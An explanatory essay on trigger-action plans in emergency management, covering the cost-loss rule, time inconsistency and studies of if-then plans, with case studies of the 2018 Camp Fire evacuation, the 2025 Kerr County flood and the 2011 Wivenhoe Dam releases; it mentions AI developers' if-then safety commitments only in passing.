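# Trigger-action plans: agreeing in advance how to act on a warning, in emergency management and in AI

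## How a trigger-action plan works

A trigger-action plan is a written plan, made before any emergency, that specifies which observation will trigger which protective action, who must carry it out, and with what money or authority. Emergency managers use such plans for evacuations, pandemics, reservoir releases and disaster relief. Since 2023, several artificial intelligence developers have adopted a similar approach called the if-then commitment. The developer promises that if a model has a particular dangerous ability, specified safeguards must be in place, and that it will delay if they are not. Both kinds of plan are meant to leave less to decide when the warning comes.

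Suppose a care home stands beside a river. The river authority runs a gauge at a bridge upstream, and in past floods the water has taken about six hours to travel from there to the home. The home's owner, its manager and the town council have signed a one-page plan. If the gauge reaches 4 metres, the senior nurse on shift calls the bus company and moves all forty residents to a school on the hill, without ringing the owner first. The owner has already paid the bus company a deposit and set money aside for the rest, and the school has given the home a key. The residents return once the gauge has stayed below 3 metres for twelve hours.

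The *warning* is the stream of gauge readings, which runs all year and most of which are insignificant. The *trigger* is the reading that obliges somebody to act. The *action* is the move to the school, described in enough detail that a nurse who joined last week could carry it out. The *responsible person* is whoever is senior nurse that night, so the plan still works when a particular nurse is on holiday. *Money or authority* means the deposit, the key and her right to act without a phone call, all of which she needs to carry out the move. The *stand-down rule* ends the action. It also matters at the start, because an owner who cannot see how an evacuation ends will be slower to agree to begin one.

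Red Cross and Red Crescent societies build plans on the same pattern for cyclones, floods and droughts. In *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action*, Amuron and Smith describe a forecast that serves as the trigger, a set of early actions, and a reserved fund that pays out when the forecast crosses the agreed level. A formal document, the Early Action Protocol, sets out the triggers, the places and each party's role. To choose a trigger, planners study the harm past disasters caused and who is exposed to the next one, then compare the available forecasts by reliability and lead time. They also calculate a return period (the average number of years between events of a given size), which gives the chance of such an event in any one year.

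### The time budget

Lead time is the time between the trigger being met and the harm arriving. A plan can work only if

lead time > decision time + action time.

The care home has six hours before the flood arrives. Without a plan, the nurse might ring the manager, who rings the owner, who wants to hear from the council, which wants one more reading. If that takes three hours, and fetching the buses and moving forty frail people takes another four, the last residents are still on the ground floor when the water comes in. With the plan, the decision takes perhaps fifteen minutes, and the nurse finishes with an hour and three quarters to spare.

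The trigger did not speed up the move itself. If the move took seven hours, even an instant decision would come too late. The home would have to shorten the move, for example by keeping a bus on site, or gain lead time by setting the trigger lower, at 3.5 metres, or by acting on a rainfall forecast before the river rises. But the earlier the signal, the more often no flood follows.

### How sure is sure enough

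A piece of arithmetic called the cost-loss rule gives the price. Let *p* be the chance of the harm, *C* the cost of acting, *L* the loss if the harm comes and nobody has acted, and *e* the share of that loss that action averts. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting costs *C* for certain, plus whatever part of the loss it fails to prevent, which on average is *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is the cheaper course when *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to

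*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

If an evacuation costs 1 unit, a flood without evacuation causes a loss of 20, and evacuation averts half of that loss, then *C* = 1, *L* = 20 and *e* = 0.5. The threshold is 1/10, so the home should move its residents whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%.

At that threshold, about nine evacuations in ten are in vain, and the residents spend a night in a school hall without a flood. The home still breaks even, because ten evacuations cost 10 units and reduce the damage from the one real flood by 10 units. Over the years, somewhat fewer than nine in ten should be in vain, because some warnings will carry a chance of flooding well above the threshold. But a manager who has never evacuated in vain has almost certainly set the trigger too high.

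The greater the loss, the more false alarms the rule tolerates. If *L* is 200, the threshold drops to 1%, and 99 out of 100 actions taken at that probability are false alarms. Waiting raises the threshold, because acting later prevents less of the loss. Suppose *L* is 20 again and the home waits some hours to learn that the chance of a flood is 40%, but by then the buses could save only a tenth of the loss. The threshold is now 1/(0.1 × 20), or 50%, so the evacuation is no longer worth its cost, although the flood is four times as likely as before.

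The rule is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. *C* has to include the harm of moving frail people at night and the trust lost with each false alarm. *p* is estimated from records where they exist and is otherwise a guess. The formula also treats costs and losses as if one person bore them all, but in the care home the owner pays for the buses and the residents are at risk from the water.

### Why anyone would give up discretion

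Discretion is the freedom to decide, when a warning arrives, whether and how to act. People tend to choose badly at that moment, even though they are free to choose what a plan would have required. The next reading will always be more informative than the last, so waiting for it always seems sensible, and repeated waits can use up the whole lead time. Discretion also exposes people to blame. If nine evacuations in ten turn out to be unnecessary, whoever orders one on her own judgement will usually have to explain it afterwards, while a nurse who followed a plan signed by the owner and the council has much less to explain.

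The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give another reason to commit in advance, which applies even when nobody is hesitant or afraid. Suppose a society would prefer that nobody built houses on a certain flood plain but, if the houses were there, would want to protect them with dams and levees. If people were sure that the government would never build levees, they would not live on the plain. But they can see that once the houses stand, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the army's engineers follow with the levees. Everybody has the facts right and the government makes the best available choice at each step, yet the result is one it could have avoided by binding itself beforehand, here with a law against building.

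The gap between the plan that is best at the outset and the choice that looks best when the moment comes is time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott show it with two periods. The government sets a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, private people make decisions x₁ and x₂, the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those decisions respond to policy, and S measures how well society does. A government with discretion chooses π₂ when x₁ already lies in the past, so it looks for the point where

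∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan from the outset has to satisfy a longer condition, in which the same left-hand side carries one more term:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

That term is the effect of a later policy on people who anticipate it, such as the effect of expected levees on building on the flood plain. It disappears if nobody's early decisions depend on what the government will do later. A river's level never depends on that, which is why Kydland and Prescott distinguish planning against nature from planning among people who form expectations. Against the water, then, the care home's trigger helps by speeding up the response and giving the nurse cover. Time inconsistency arises from the people around her. If the owner expects the council to send boats in any case, he has little reason to pay for buses, so a council that wants him to pay must convince him that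 no boats will come. The public may well treat such a promise as what the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* calls "cheap talk", because it has watched officials relent after earlier floods.

Thomas Schelling and Jon Elster also worked on this problem. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a negotiation can gain by visibly throwing options away, because the other side then has no hope of changing its mind. Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), wrote about people who expect their own judgement to fail. Ulysses knows that he will steer for the rocks when he hears the Sirens' song, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He needs the crew because the rope would be of little use if he could reach the knots himself.

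### What the experiments on if-then plans found

Psychologists have tested if-then plans on individuals for decades, under the name "implementation intentions." A person who wants to exercise more adds a plan such as "If I finish lunch on a workday, then I will go for a walk." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 independent tests, which had more than 8,000 participants according to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011). The average effect on reaching the goal was d = 0.65, meaning that planners did better than the comparison group by 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the median planner did better than about 74% of the people without a plan.

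Later estimates are lower. A 2024 synthesis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found an overall effect of d = 0.36, and 0.27 for behaviour alone, according to The Behavioral Scientist's online guide *Implementation Intentions*. Small studies that find nothing often stay unpublished, which inflates such averages. One correction for this left the overall figure at 0.35, while another cut it to 0.15. Estimates for healthy eating have also fallen. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* reports successive estimates of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, the last of which dropped to 0.12 after correction, though these figures mix if-then plans with other kinds of planning.

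Results from field trials vary as much. In one trial that the Behavioral Scientist describes, callers asked registered Democrats in Pennsylvania when they would vote in the 2008 primary, where they would set out from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8%, compared with 42.9% among people who were not called, in a sample of 287,228. Among 114 women at an English medical practice, 92% of those who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended one, compared with 69% of the others; both groups were already keen. The gym experiment in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, which had 877 subjects, asked members to pick the days and times they would go over the next two weeks. It did not reproduce the gains that earlier trials had found for one-off acts such as voting. On balance, if-then plans probably help individuals modestly, and help most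 with a single act they already want to perform.

The 2006 figure may not carry over to organisations. As *Goal Pursuit in Organizational Health Interventions* points out, the studies behind it mostly dealt with individuals, took place in laboratories, or both. The closest test on a group is still far from a test on an organisation. In *Planning and Performance in Small Groups*, Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2017) had trios of students hold up a medicine ball for as long as they could, twice. Between rounds, some trios adopted a shared if-then plan for when their muscles began to hurt, and others wrote down the same advice without the if-then form. Trios with the if-then plan improved by about 20 seconds on average, while those with only the advice got worse by about 18. The result rests on 47 trios and on the change between rounds. The trios with the if-then plan had started much lower,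 at 140 seconds against 194, and they still let go sooner in the second round, at 160 seconds against 176.

A larger sample would still leave a gap, because the plans work differently in the two settings. The psychologists think planning helps a person notice the cue and start sooner. In the care home, one person reads the gauge, another holds the money, and the manager who wrote the plan may have left. The main obstacle is more often that someone with a say would rather the plan weren't triggered, and seldom that people forget. *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups* makes the related point that a group strongly committed to a shared goal may still not reach it if each member gains by leaving the effort to the others.

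### The case against deciding early

The people who write a rule know less than the people who will be there when it is triggered. Suppose the gauge reads 4 metres on a night when the hill road is icy. Driving forty frail residents up it could do more harm than the flood, but the plan was written in June and doesn't mention ice. Strict rules also produce results that few people would defend. The St. Louis Fed gives the example of a river that seldom floods but one day sweeps homes away. Under a rule of no bail-outs, the victims would have to recover without help, even though they had little reason to expect the flood.

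Kydland and Prescott do not answer this objection, which is about ignorance, because they assume an agreed goal and policymakers who know what their actions will do. They do show that the best plan will often be one that its makers later want to drop, so the wish to drop it is poor evidence that it was wrong. The nurse on the icy night has learned something that the planners did not know, but an owner who balks at the bus company's bill is objecting to a price he already agreed to.

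Many plans therefore contain an escape clause, which lets someone set the action aside under stated conditions. The nurse might stay if the road is impassable, provided that she records why and moves everyone upstairs. The clause lets people act on information that arrives after the plan is written, but it also reopens the decision when time is shortest, and a person under pressure can usually find a condition that seems to fit. How wide the clause should be depends largely on how much the planners could have known. It can be narrow for a river with a fifty-year history of floods, but should be wider for a hazard that nobody has yet seen.

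### Three ways a trigger goes wrong

A vague trigger, such as "Evacuate if the river becomes dangerous", leaves the whole decision to be made during the emergency. The Behavioral Scientist gives an everyday example, "If I have time, then I will study", which leaves the hardest decision unresolved. Planners can test a trigger for vagueness in advance by giving two people the same readings and seeing whether they agree without discussion.

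People can also dispute whether a clear trigger has been reached. Suppose the plan sets the trigger at 4 metres and the gauge shows 4.1, but the owner says that driftwood has jammed the float. Better wording of the threshold will not settle this, so the planners have to decide beforehand which instrument counts, who reads it, and what happens when it fails or two gauges give different readings. They should also avoid having the gauge read by whoever pays for the buses, since that person may have a financial reason to deny that the trigger has been reached.

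The remaining fault is a clear trigger tied to the wrong proxy (a proxy is something measurable that stands in for the danger itself). The gauge can give an accurate, undisputed reading of 2 metres all night while a side stream that joins the river below the bridge floods the home. Greater precision or honesty in reading the gauge would not have helped, and everyone would have thought the plan was working until the water arrived. Planners can look for this fault by testing the trigger against any past floods and by adding a second signal, such as local rainfall.

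The faults need separate fixes, and fixing one can cause another. Planners who replace "dangerous" with a number will tend to choose something they can already measure, and the gauge may be at the bridge only because it was easy to install there.

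## Evacuation triggers in the Camp Fire of 2018 and the Texas floods of 2025

A river gauge can stay in one place because the water always comes from upstream, but a wildfire can start almost anywhere. A town that wants a fire trigger therefore has to draw a line on the map and agree that people leave when a fire crosses it. Incident commanders, the officers who run the response, usually pick a landmark. In an example from Li et al. (2015), the commander recommends evacuation to residents in the fire's path once it crosses a ridgeline. People are likely to notice when a fire crosses a landmark, a quality Li et al. (2017) call prominence. But a ridge is little use as a trigger if fire can spread from it to the town in an hour and the town needs three hours to empty.

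### Running the fire backwards

In 2005 Cova, Dennison, Kim and Moritz proposed computing the line instead. Their method became a model called WUIVAC (for Wildland–Urban Interface Evacuation). A fire-spread model uses the slope, vegetation and wind in each cell of a grid around the town to estimate how fast fire would move into the neighbouring cells. Planners convert those speeds into travel times, then work outwards from the town, against the direction of burning, adding up times along the quickest path until the total equals the time needed to evacuate the town. The cells where they stop form a ring of trigger points around the town, which Fryer et al. (2013) call a trigger buffer. The ring is seldom circular because fire spreads faster with the wind and uphill, so the ring extends farther upwind and down any slope below the town.

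On flat, uniform ground the calculation shrinks to one line:

trigger distance = fire speed × time needed to clear the town.

If a town needs three hours to evacuate and the fire moves at 2 km/h, the trigger line should be 6 km out, or 12 km out if the fire moves at 4 km/h. If planners assume 2 km/h and the fire comes at 4 km/h, it will reach the town an hour and a half after crossing the line, when the evacuation is half done, even if everyone follows the plan.

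Half an hour spent reaching residents also counts as clearing time, and it moves the line out by another 1 km at 2 km/h or 2 km at 4 km/h.

A line on a map therefore depends on an assumption about speed that the map doesn't show. The early WUIVAC runs assumed a constant wind. Larsen et al. (2011) let the wind change during the fire and compared the resulting buffers with the spread of the 2003 Cedar Fire in southern California. Fryer et al. varied the predicted fire behaviour, the crews and their tactics to see how much the buffer moved. Planners can draw several buffers and choose one each morning from the wind forecast, or draw a single buffer for the worst wind and accept more unnecessary evacuations. The clearing time is also uncertain. Early models used a figure supplied by the decision maker, while later ones estimate it by simulating the traffic.

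### Paradise, 8 November 2018

Paradise, a Californian town of about 26,500 people, stands on a ridge in the Sierra Nevada foothills, with four roads leading south and one leading north. *A Case Study of the Camp Fire* (Maranghides, Link and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reconstructs what happened there from radio logs, emergency calls and interviews with responders.

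Butte County's evacuation plan was in its fifth version and ran to more than 200 pages, and its Paradise section was the most developed. The planners knew that the roads would jam if everybody left at once, so they divided the town into 14 zones that could be evacuated one at a time or in groups. They also worked out where to post police officers and barricades, and how to switch inbound lanes to outbound traffic (contraflow). More than 100 responders practised in 2016, and residents received maps in the post as late as April 2018. The incident commander was to decide when to evacuate a zone, based on what crews reported.

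The plan depended on evacuating a few zones at a time. Evacuating the three zones along Pentz Road, on the town's eastern edge, would put 316 households on each outbound lane. Evacuating the whole town would put 927 on each, even if every lane ran outbound. Using only the seven southbound lanes that drivers used during the fire would put 1,588 on each.

The fire started at about 6:20 a.m. near the hamlet of Pulga, some 12 km north-east of Paradise, and burned through the community of Concow before reaching Paradise. The table gives the times of the incident commander's evacuation requests, which reached residents later, and of the first fire that NIST could place in each zone.

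| Zone | Warning | Order | First recorded fire | Order came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulga | none | 6:55 | 6:58 | 3 min before fire |
| Concow | 7:22 | 7:37 | 6:45 | 52 min after |
| Paradise 3 and 8 | 7:32 | 7:46 | 7:50 and 7:49 | 4 and 3 min before |
| Paradise 14 | 7:32 | 7:46 | 8:47 | 61 min before |
| Paradise 7 | 7:55 | 8:01 | 8:00 | 1 min after |
| Paradise 2 | 7:55 | 8:01 | 8:15 | 14 min before |
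| Paradise 13 | 7:55 | 8:01 | 9:00 | 59 min before |
| Paradise 1, 4, 5, 9 and 11 | 8:01 | 8:49 | 8:30 to 8:43 | 6 to 19 min after |
| Paradise 6, 10 and 12 | 8:01 | not named | 7:57, 10:30 and 8:30 | – |

The Concow row makes events there look worse than they were, because the 6:45 fire was burning on a ridge about 1.6 km from the nearest house, and residents first reported flames in their yards at 7:30. Maranghides and colleagues also point out that the commander did not have this information at the time, because he had few crews on the ground and was relying on reports that were already out of date.

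The zone plan stopped working at about eight o'clock, because wind-blown embers had started fires in several parts of town at once and the whole town had to leave together. About 30 of these fires started before the main front arrived, according to NIST's *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations*. At 8:03 the county's emergency command centre ordered everybody out, but at 8:14 the town's Facebook page told residents outside six eastern zones that they were only under a warning. The incident commander didn't know about the order, and at 8:49 he asked for the evacuation of zones that police had been emptying for 46 minutes.

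Many people received no official warning. Paradise had no sirens, and the county's automated phone service, CodeRED, called only those who had signed up, generally fewer than 40% of residents. People answered at about 31% of the numbers it dialled in Paradise and neighbouring Magalia. NIST found no record of any automated call to zones 4, 9 and 10.

A distance trigger would have come too late for an orderly evacuation of Paradise, even if officials had acted on the first 911 call. The fire covered the 12 km to the first burning spot in the town in about an hour and a half, or roughly 8 km/h, and Maranghides and colleagues put the spread by embers at 6 to 10 km/h. At those speeds, a town that needs three hours to evacuate would have to draw its line 18 to 30 km out. The fire started well inside that line.

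Three hours was not realistic either. Most of the evacuation took place between 8 a.m. and 2:15 p.m., and for 68% of that time fire had closed at least two of the four southern roads. The formula treats the fire's speed and the clearing time as independent, but a fast fire also lengthens the clearing time by closing roads while people are still on them.

An earlier trigger would still have helped part of the town. The first fire engine crew saw the fire at 6:44. If the plan had been to evacuate the Pentz Road zones for any fire in that canyon on a day of strong wind, residents there would have had 65 minutes before the first flames, instead of the three that the actual order gave them. Maranghides and colleagues estimated that getting out from upper Pentz Road would take at least 33 minutes, with no fire, smoke or rush hour and no time to pack, so 65 minutes would probably have got many of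 them off the ridge. The drawback is that residents would also have to leave for fires that crews then put out, perhaps several times for each fire that reached them. Even that trigger would have come too late for the rest of Paradise, where only a trigger based on the weather forecast, before any fire started, could have given enough time.

Eighty-five people died, but the decisions made in advance did some good. Public works staff and police had rehearsed contraflow and put it into use quickly, and Maranghides and colleagues credit the 2016 exercise with speeding the commander's orders between agencies. Where people could not leave by road, responders improvised, sheltering at least 1,200 people in 31 car parks, wide stretches of road and buildings. Only four of these places were among the 18 assembly points in the county's plan. Li et al. (2017) note that sheltering may be the better advice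 when a fire moves too fast for people to get out. Link and Maranghides (2026), in *Lessons learned from community-scale use of temporary refuge areas*, want plans to cover fires that come without notice, with refuges chosen beforehand. A trigger-action plan for such a town needs a second action for when there is too little time left for the first. Butte County has since drawn new evacuation zones for the whole county, and Paradise was installing sirens when NIST published its study in 2023.

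### Kerr County, 4 July 2025

The flood on the Guadalupe River in central Texas killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County, according to the September 2025 count in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). Thirty-seven of the dead in Kerr County were children, and two people were still missing. At Hunt, the riverside community where the gauge recorded the great rise, the warning came well ahead of the flood, so the speed of the water was less of an obstacle than it might seem.

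The National Weather Service grades its alerts. A flood watch means conditions favour flooding, a flash flood warning means flooding is under way, imminent or highly likely, and a flash flood emergency, which is very rare, means a severe threat to life. The federal system automatically sends warnings tagged as threatening "considerable" or "catastrophic" damage to mobile phones in the area. The local forecast office had decided to put one of those tags on every flash flood warning it issued, so that all of them would reach phones.

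The office issued a watch at 1:18 p.m. on 3 July and emailed its partners, including Kerr County, that afternoon and evening. The watch did not trigger phone alerts. At 1:14 a.m. the office issued a flash flood warning for an area that included Hunt, which set off alerts on phones and radios. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the river had barely begun to rise by then. It reached flood stage at Hunt at about 3 a.m., 106 minutes after the warning. The weather service's goal for lead time is 65 minutes, though its parent agency objects that this is an average for all warnings and not a test of any one. Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, got its first phone alert at 5:34, 26 minutes before the river there reached flood stage.

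The forecasters began trying to call the county at 3:38 a.m. They failed to reach the emergency management coordinator at 3:39 and 4:42, and the sheriff's office three times between 3:40 and 3:43. They wanted to warn officials and to learn what was happening, since the river's South Fork has no gauge above Hunt. Without an answer, they declared a flash flood emergency at 4:03 based on radar and rain gauges. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the coordinator at 6:19.

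Dispatchers in the county were taking flood calls from about 3:30, and one team of two handled more than 600 in the first few hours, according to Ligon, a reporter who summarised the sheriff's testimony to state lawmakers. The sheriff slept until 4:20, Click2Houston (2025) reported from the same hearing. At 4:22 a firefighter watching water cover the highway at Hunt asked over the radio for a CodeRED alert, according to dispatch audio cited by KSAT (2025). The county sent one at 5:02, eight minutes before the gauge at Hunt gave its last reading, 37.52 feet. The Texas Tribune could not establish who authorised the alert (*As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information*, 2025). According to Ligon's summary, the 1:14 warning itself went out on CodeRED, which is hard to reconcile with a firefighter asking for an alert three hours later.

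It is not settled whether Kerr County had a written rule tying a local action to a grade of warning, as the Inspector General examined the weather service, not the county. If a rule existed, there is little sign that anyone followed it that night. News From The States found it unclear whether officials did anything after the watch. No local action followed the 1:14 warning for hours, and the response seems to have started with a request from a firefighter at the water's edge. The warning did not trigger a set action, so the decision fell to whoever was awake, and the officials with the authority to act were in bed.

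The agreed action could have been as modest as having the duty dispatcher wake the coordinator and call every riverside camp and caravan park when a flash flood warning came at night. That would have started the calls at 1:14 a.m., while the water at Hunt was still low. A plan that waited for the flash flood emergency, a surer signal, would have started them an hour after the river there passed flood stage.

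The objection to such a rule is that warnings are common in a region nicknamed Flash Flood Alley. Kerr County officials said afterwards that they had been reluctant to "cry wolf", according to WTOP's *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems after last year's deadly disaster* (2026), an Associated Press story. The forecast office's choice to send every warning to phones may have made the problem worse, since residents could then infer less from a warning about how bad the flood would be. The cost-loss rule suggests a graded response. Waking a coordinator and calling the camps takes little enough effort to do on every warning, and walking children to higher ground for a few hours takes only a little more. Ordering a town to evacuate is far more disruptive and can wait for stronger evidence, provided that somebody is awake and watching for it.

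Texas has since spent mostly on getting warnings out. Officials promised better flood-warning systems, tighter safety rules for children's camps and improvements to water infrastructure, but the work was far from finished when the rivers rose again in July 2026. The weather service has filled the post of the meteorologist who plans with local officials, which was vacant on the night of the 2025 flood. New sirens and money help a decision reach people faster, but they don't settle who makes the decision or which warning should prompt it.

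The 2026 flood went much better. Kerr County, which had sent no wireless alerts the year before, sent four, and the city of Kerrville sent one. Kerrville opened its emergency centre at around 2 a.m., roughly an hour before the weather service declared an emergency, according to *How Thursday unfolded*, Amestoy's timeline for a local paper. The Texas Tribune reported in *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood* (2026) that state and local officials had confirmed two deaths across the region. How much the reforms helped is uncertain, because the rain fell over several days, often in daylight, and the river at Hunt peaked at 20.5 feet, 17 feet lower than in 2025.

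Not every county changed. The Associated Press found no wireless alerts listed from agencies in Uvalde County, where flooding was also severe, though they may have warned people by other means. In Kerr County, the officials who acted early and the residents still had the previous July's flood fresh in mind. A written trigger would matter most some years from now, when the coordinator on duty may not have been there for that flood.

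## Reservoir release at Wivenhoe Dam in the 2011 Brisbane flood

At Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of the Australian city of Brisbane, engineers worked in shifts day and night through the flood of January 2011. Their manual set out four release strategies and the lake levels at which to move between them, and one of the engineers on duty had written it. Large parts of Brisbane still flooded, and an inquiry and two courts spent much of the next ten years examining whether the engineers had followed the manual.

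The dam stores drinking water up to a lake level of 67 metres, about 1.17 million megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres). Above that level it has room for another 1.42 million megalitres, which its operators keep empty to hold back floods. Releasing water early floods low bridges and cuts off rural communities. If the operators draw the lake below 67 metres and the rain then doesn't come, the city also loses part of its water supply. Queenslanders were more used to worrying about water shortages. In *Queensland floods* (Pritchard, 2012), the head of the state's inquiry blames years of drought for complacency about floods.

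If the operators wait, the empty space fills and they have to release water when the river below is already high. Waiting also puts the dam at risk, because Wivenhoe is a rockfill dam and can breach if water flows over the top. Since 2005 it has had fuse plugs, sections of embankment that wash out before the main wall is in danger. The first washes out when the lake reaches 75.7 metres and releases about 2,000 cubic metres of water a second (m³/s), which nobody can shut off.

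A release of 1,900 m³/s, enough to close nearly every bridge on the river below the dam, frees about 164,000 megalitres in a day, or 12% of the flood space. To free much more than that, operators have to start days before the rain.

### The manual's four strategies

The manual ranked the engineers' aims. The safety of the dam came first, then keeping urban areas dry, then limiting disruption to rural life, then ending the flood with the lake full. Each strategy gave up a lower aim to protect a higher one. *Advice of John Jerrard QC* (Jerrard, 2012), a barrister's review for Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission, sets out the details.

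| Strategy | Predicted lake level | Limit on flow | First concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | up to 68.5 m | 1,900 m³/s | keeping rural bridges open |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | the river's natural peak, or 3,500 m³/s at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill if those are lower | changing over from bridges to the city |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | 4,000 m³/s at Moggill | keeping urban areas dry |
| W4 | above 74 m | none | the dam itself |

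Lowood and Moggill are gauges on the river below the dam, downstream of two tributaries, Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, whose water the dam cannot hold back. The planners assumed the river could carry at most 4,000 m³/s at Moggill without damaging the city. Within W1 the engineers were to let the bridges flood one at a time. The first flooded at 50 m³/s.

A predicted lake level triggered each step, and the manual told engineers to predict it "using the best forecast rainfall and stream flow information available at the time". But another passage told them to leave W1 if the level "reaches" 68.5 metres, which suggests a measured level rather than a predicted one.

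A rough calculation shows how much the predicted lake level depends on what the engineer counts. Suppose the lake stands at 67.3 metres and forecasters expect 100 mm of rain over two days on the dam's catchment of 7,000 square kilometres. If half of that 700,000 megalitres runs off into the lake and the gates stay shut, the lake rises by about 3 metres. An engineer who counts only the rain that has already fallen predicts a level near 67.3 metres and stays in W1. One who counts the forecast rain predicts about 70 metres, and should already be thinking about the city instead of the bridges. But an engineer who counts both the forecast rain and two days of releases at 1,900 m³/s, which would remove about 330,000 megalitres, predicts roughly 67.5 metres and stays in W1.

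The Wivenhoe engineers based their predictions mostly on rain that had already fallen. According to Jerrard, they believed the Bureau of Meteorology's forecasts were almost always unreliable and so rarely used them to choose a strategy. But leaving out forecast rain amounts to forecasting that the rain will stop. Rob van den Honert, quoted in Pielke's (2011) *Certain Ignorance versus Uncertain Uncertainty*, similarly complained that a predicted level depends on expected inflow, which depends almost entirely on the rainfall forecast.

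### 6 to 12 January 2011

Three floods passed through the dam in December. The operators shut the gates on 2 January after the last of them, with the lake at 67.1 metres. The table covers the next flood, using levels and releases from Jerrard. Its last two columns give the strategy in force according to the March 2011 report by Seqwater, the dam's state-owned operator, and according to the Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry a year later.

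| Time | Lake level | Release | Seqwater's report | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 6 Jan, 9 a.m. | 67.32 m | gates shut | W1 | W1 |
| Fri 7 Jan, 10 p.m. | 68.26 m | 403 m³/s | W1 | W1 |
| Sat 8 Jan, 8 a.m. | 68.52 m | 927 m³/s | W3 begins | still W1 |
| Sun 9 Jan, 7 p.m. | 69.24 m | 1,428 m³/s | W3 | W3 begins |
| Tue 11 Jan, 8 a.m. | 73.7 m | 2,753 m³/s | W4 begins | W4 begins |
| Tue 11 Jan, 7 p.m. | 74.97 m | 7,500 m³/s | W4 | W4 |

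The duty engineer declared the flood on Thursday morning, with up to 150 mm more rain expected over the next two days. The gates stayed shut until 3 p.m. on Friday, because W1 required the engineers to avoid submerging the bridges too early. On Saturday morning the lake passed 68.5 metres. That evening Robert Ayre, the senior flood engineer, wrote that the event would require W2. When the four engineers conferred on Sunday afternoon, one noted in the log that they were at "the top end of W1 and the bottom end of W2". By seven that evening they were planning to release more than 1,900 m³/s, and they rang the local councils to warn of damaging floods.

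During the flood, at 12:45 a.m. on Monday, Brisbane City Council told the flood centre that the safe flow at Moggill was lower than the manual's limit of 4,000 m³/s. The engineers kept the flow there below 3,500 m³/s until 2:30 that afternoon, when the rising lake forced them to release more water.

Inflow peaked on Monday morning and reached a higher peak on Tuesday afternoon. The dam absorbed the first peak but had no room for the second. Ayre estimated that 610 mm of rain fell on the lake, where there were no gauges, in nine hours on Tuesday. The engineers moved to W4 at 8 a.m., releases passed 4,000 m³/s at 1 p.m., and the lake peaked 73 centimetres below the first fuse plug. On Wednesday they held the release at 2,500 m³/s for several hours.

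Better use of the Bureau's forecasts might not have changed much at the end. Seqwater reported that five of them, covering Saturday afternoon to Tuesday morning, underestimated the rain by an average of 225%. The percentage only makes sense as a share of the forecast, so on average at least twice as much rain fell as the Bureau expected. Jerrard points out that by 9:56 on Monday morning a private forecaster was warning clients of falls above 100 to 150 mm in places. This was useful, but by then little more than a day was left to make room in the reservoir.

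### The inquiry

Seqwater and its engineers had argued that they were free to give forecast rain "zero weight" however others read the manual, and that any ambiguity others found in it was "of little moment" (The Australian, 2011). In the Commission's interim report of August 2011, the Commissioner, Cate Holmes, a serving judge, rejected this argument. She found that the engineers had failed to comply with the requirement to predict the lake level from the best forecast rainfall and to choose a strategy accordingly. She also recommended that the next manual define "best forecast rainfall" (Parisi, 2011).

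In January 2012 The Australian reported on documents that contradicted Seqwater's account of when the strategies had changed, and the Commission reopened its hearings. The Commission found that the engineers had written several accounts soon after the flood, and that no two agreed. One, from 15 January, put W2 in force from Saturday morning. A log from the same day put the start of W2 at 3:30 p.m. on Sunday. A briefing for the minister put W2 in place by Sunday evening and W3 by Monday morning. The March report omitted W2 and put the start of W3 on Saturday.

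John Tibaldi, who had drafted the manual and most of the March report, explained why he skipped W2. The manual's flowchart called for W2 if flows would probably stay below 3,500 m³/s at Lowood and 4,000 m³/s at Moggill, which was the case on Saturday. Four pages later, the description of W2 also required the engineers to keep the river below its natural peak, the flow it would reach without the dam. At Lowood that peak was 530 m³/s. To comply, they would have had to cut releases from more than 900 m³/s to between 80 and 153 m³/s while the lake was rising. Jerrard calls the strategy, as defined, "wishful thinking".

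One way to test a trigger for vagueness is to give two people the same readings (Section 1). Seqwater unintentionally ran that test when it commissioned reviews of its own conduct. Brian Shannon read the description of W2 and concluded that nobody could have used it, while Leonard McDonald followed the flowchart and could not see why the engineers had bypassed W2.

The Commission concluded that Tibaldi had assumed the engineers complied and worked backwards to the changes of strategy that compliance would have required. It found no sign that anybody had consciously adopted W3 on Saturday, and held that this was itself a breach. It said an engineer had to choose the strategy and could not "sit back and let the strategy be dictated by the lake level". On that interpretation, the manual is less like a trigger-action plan than it looks, because a trigger is meant to let a measurement dictate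 the action. The Commission thought the lake levels determined when engineers had to exercise judgement. The engineers had used their judgement on the releases and paid little attention to the strategy names.

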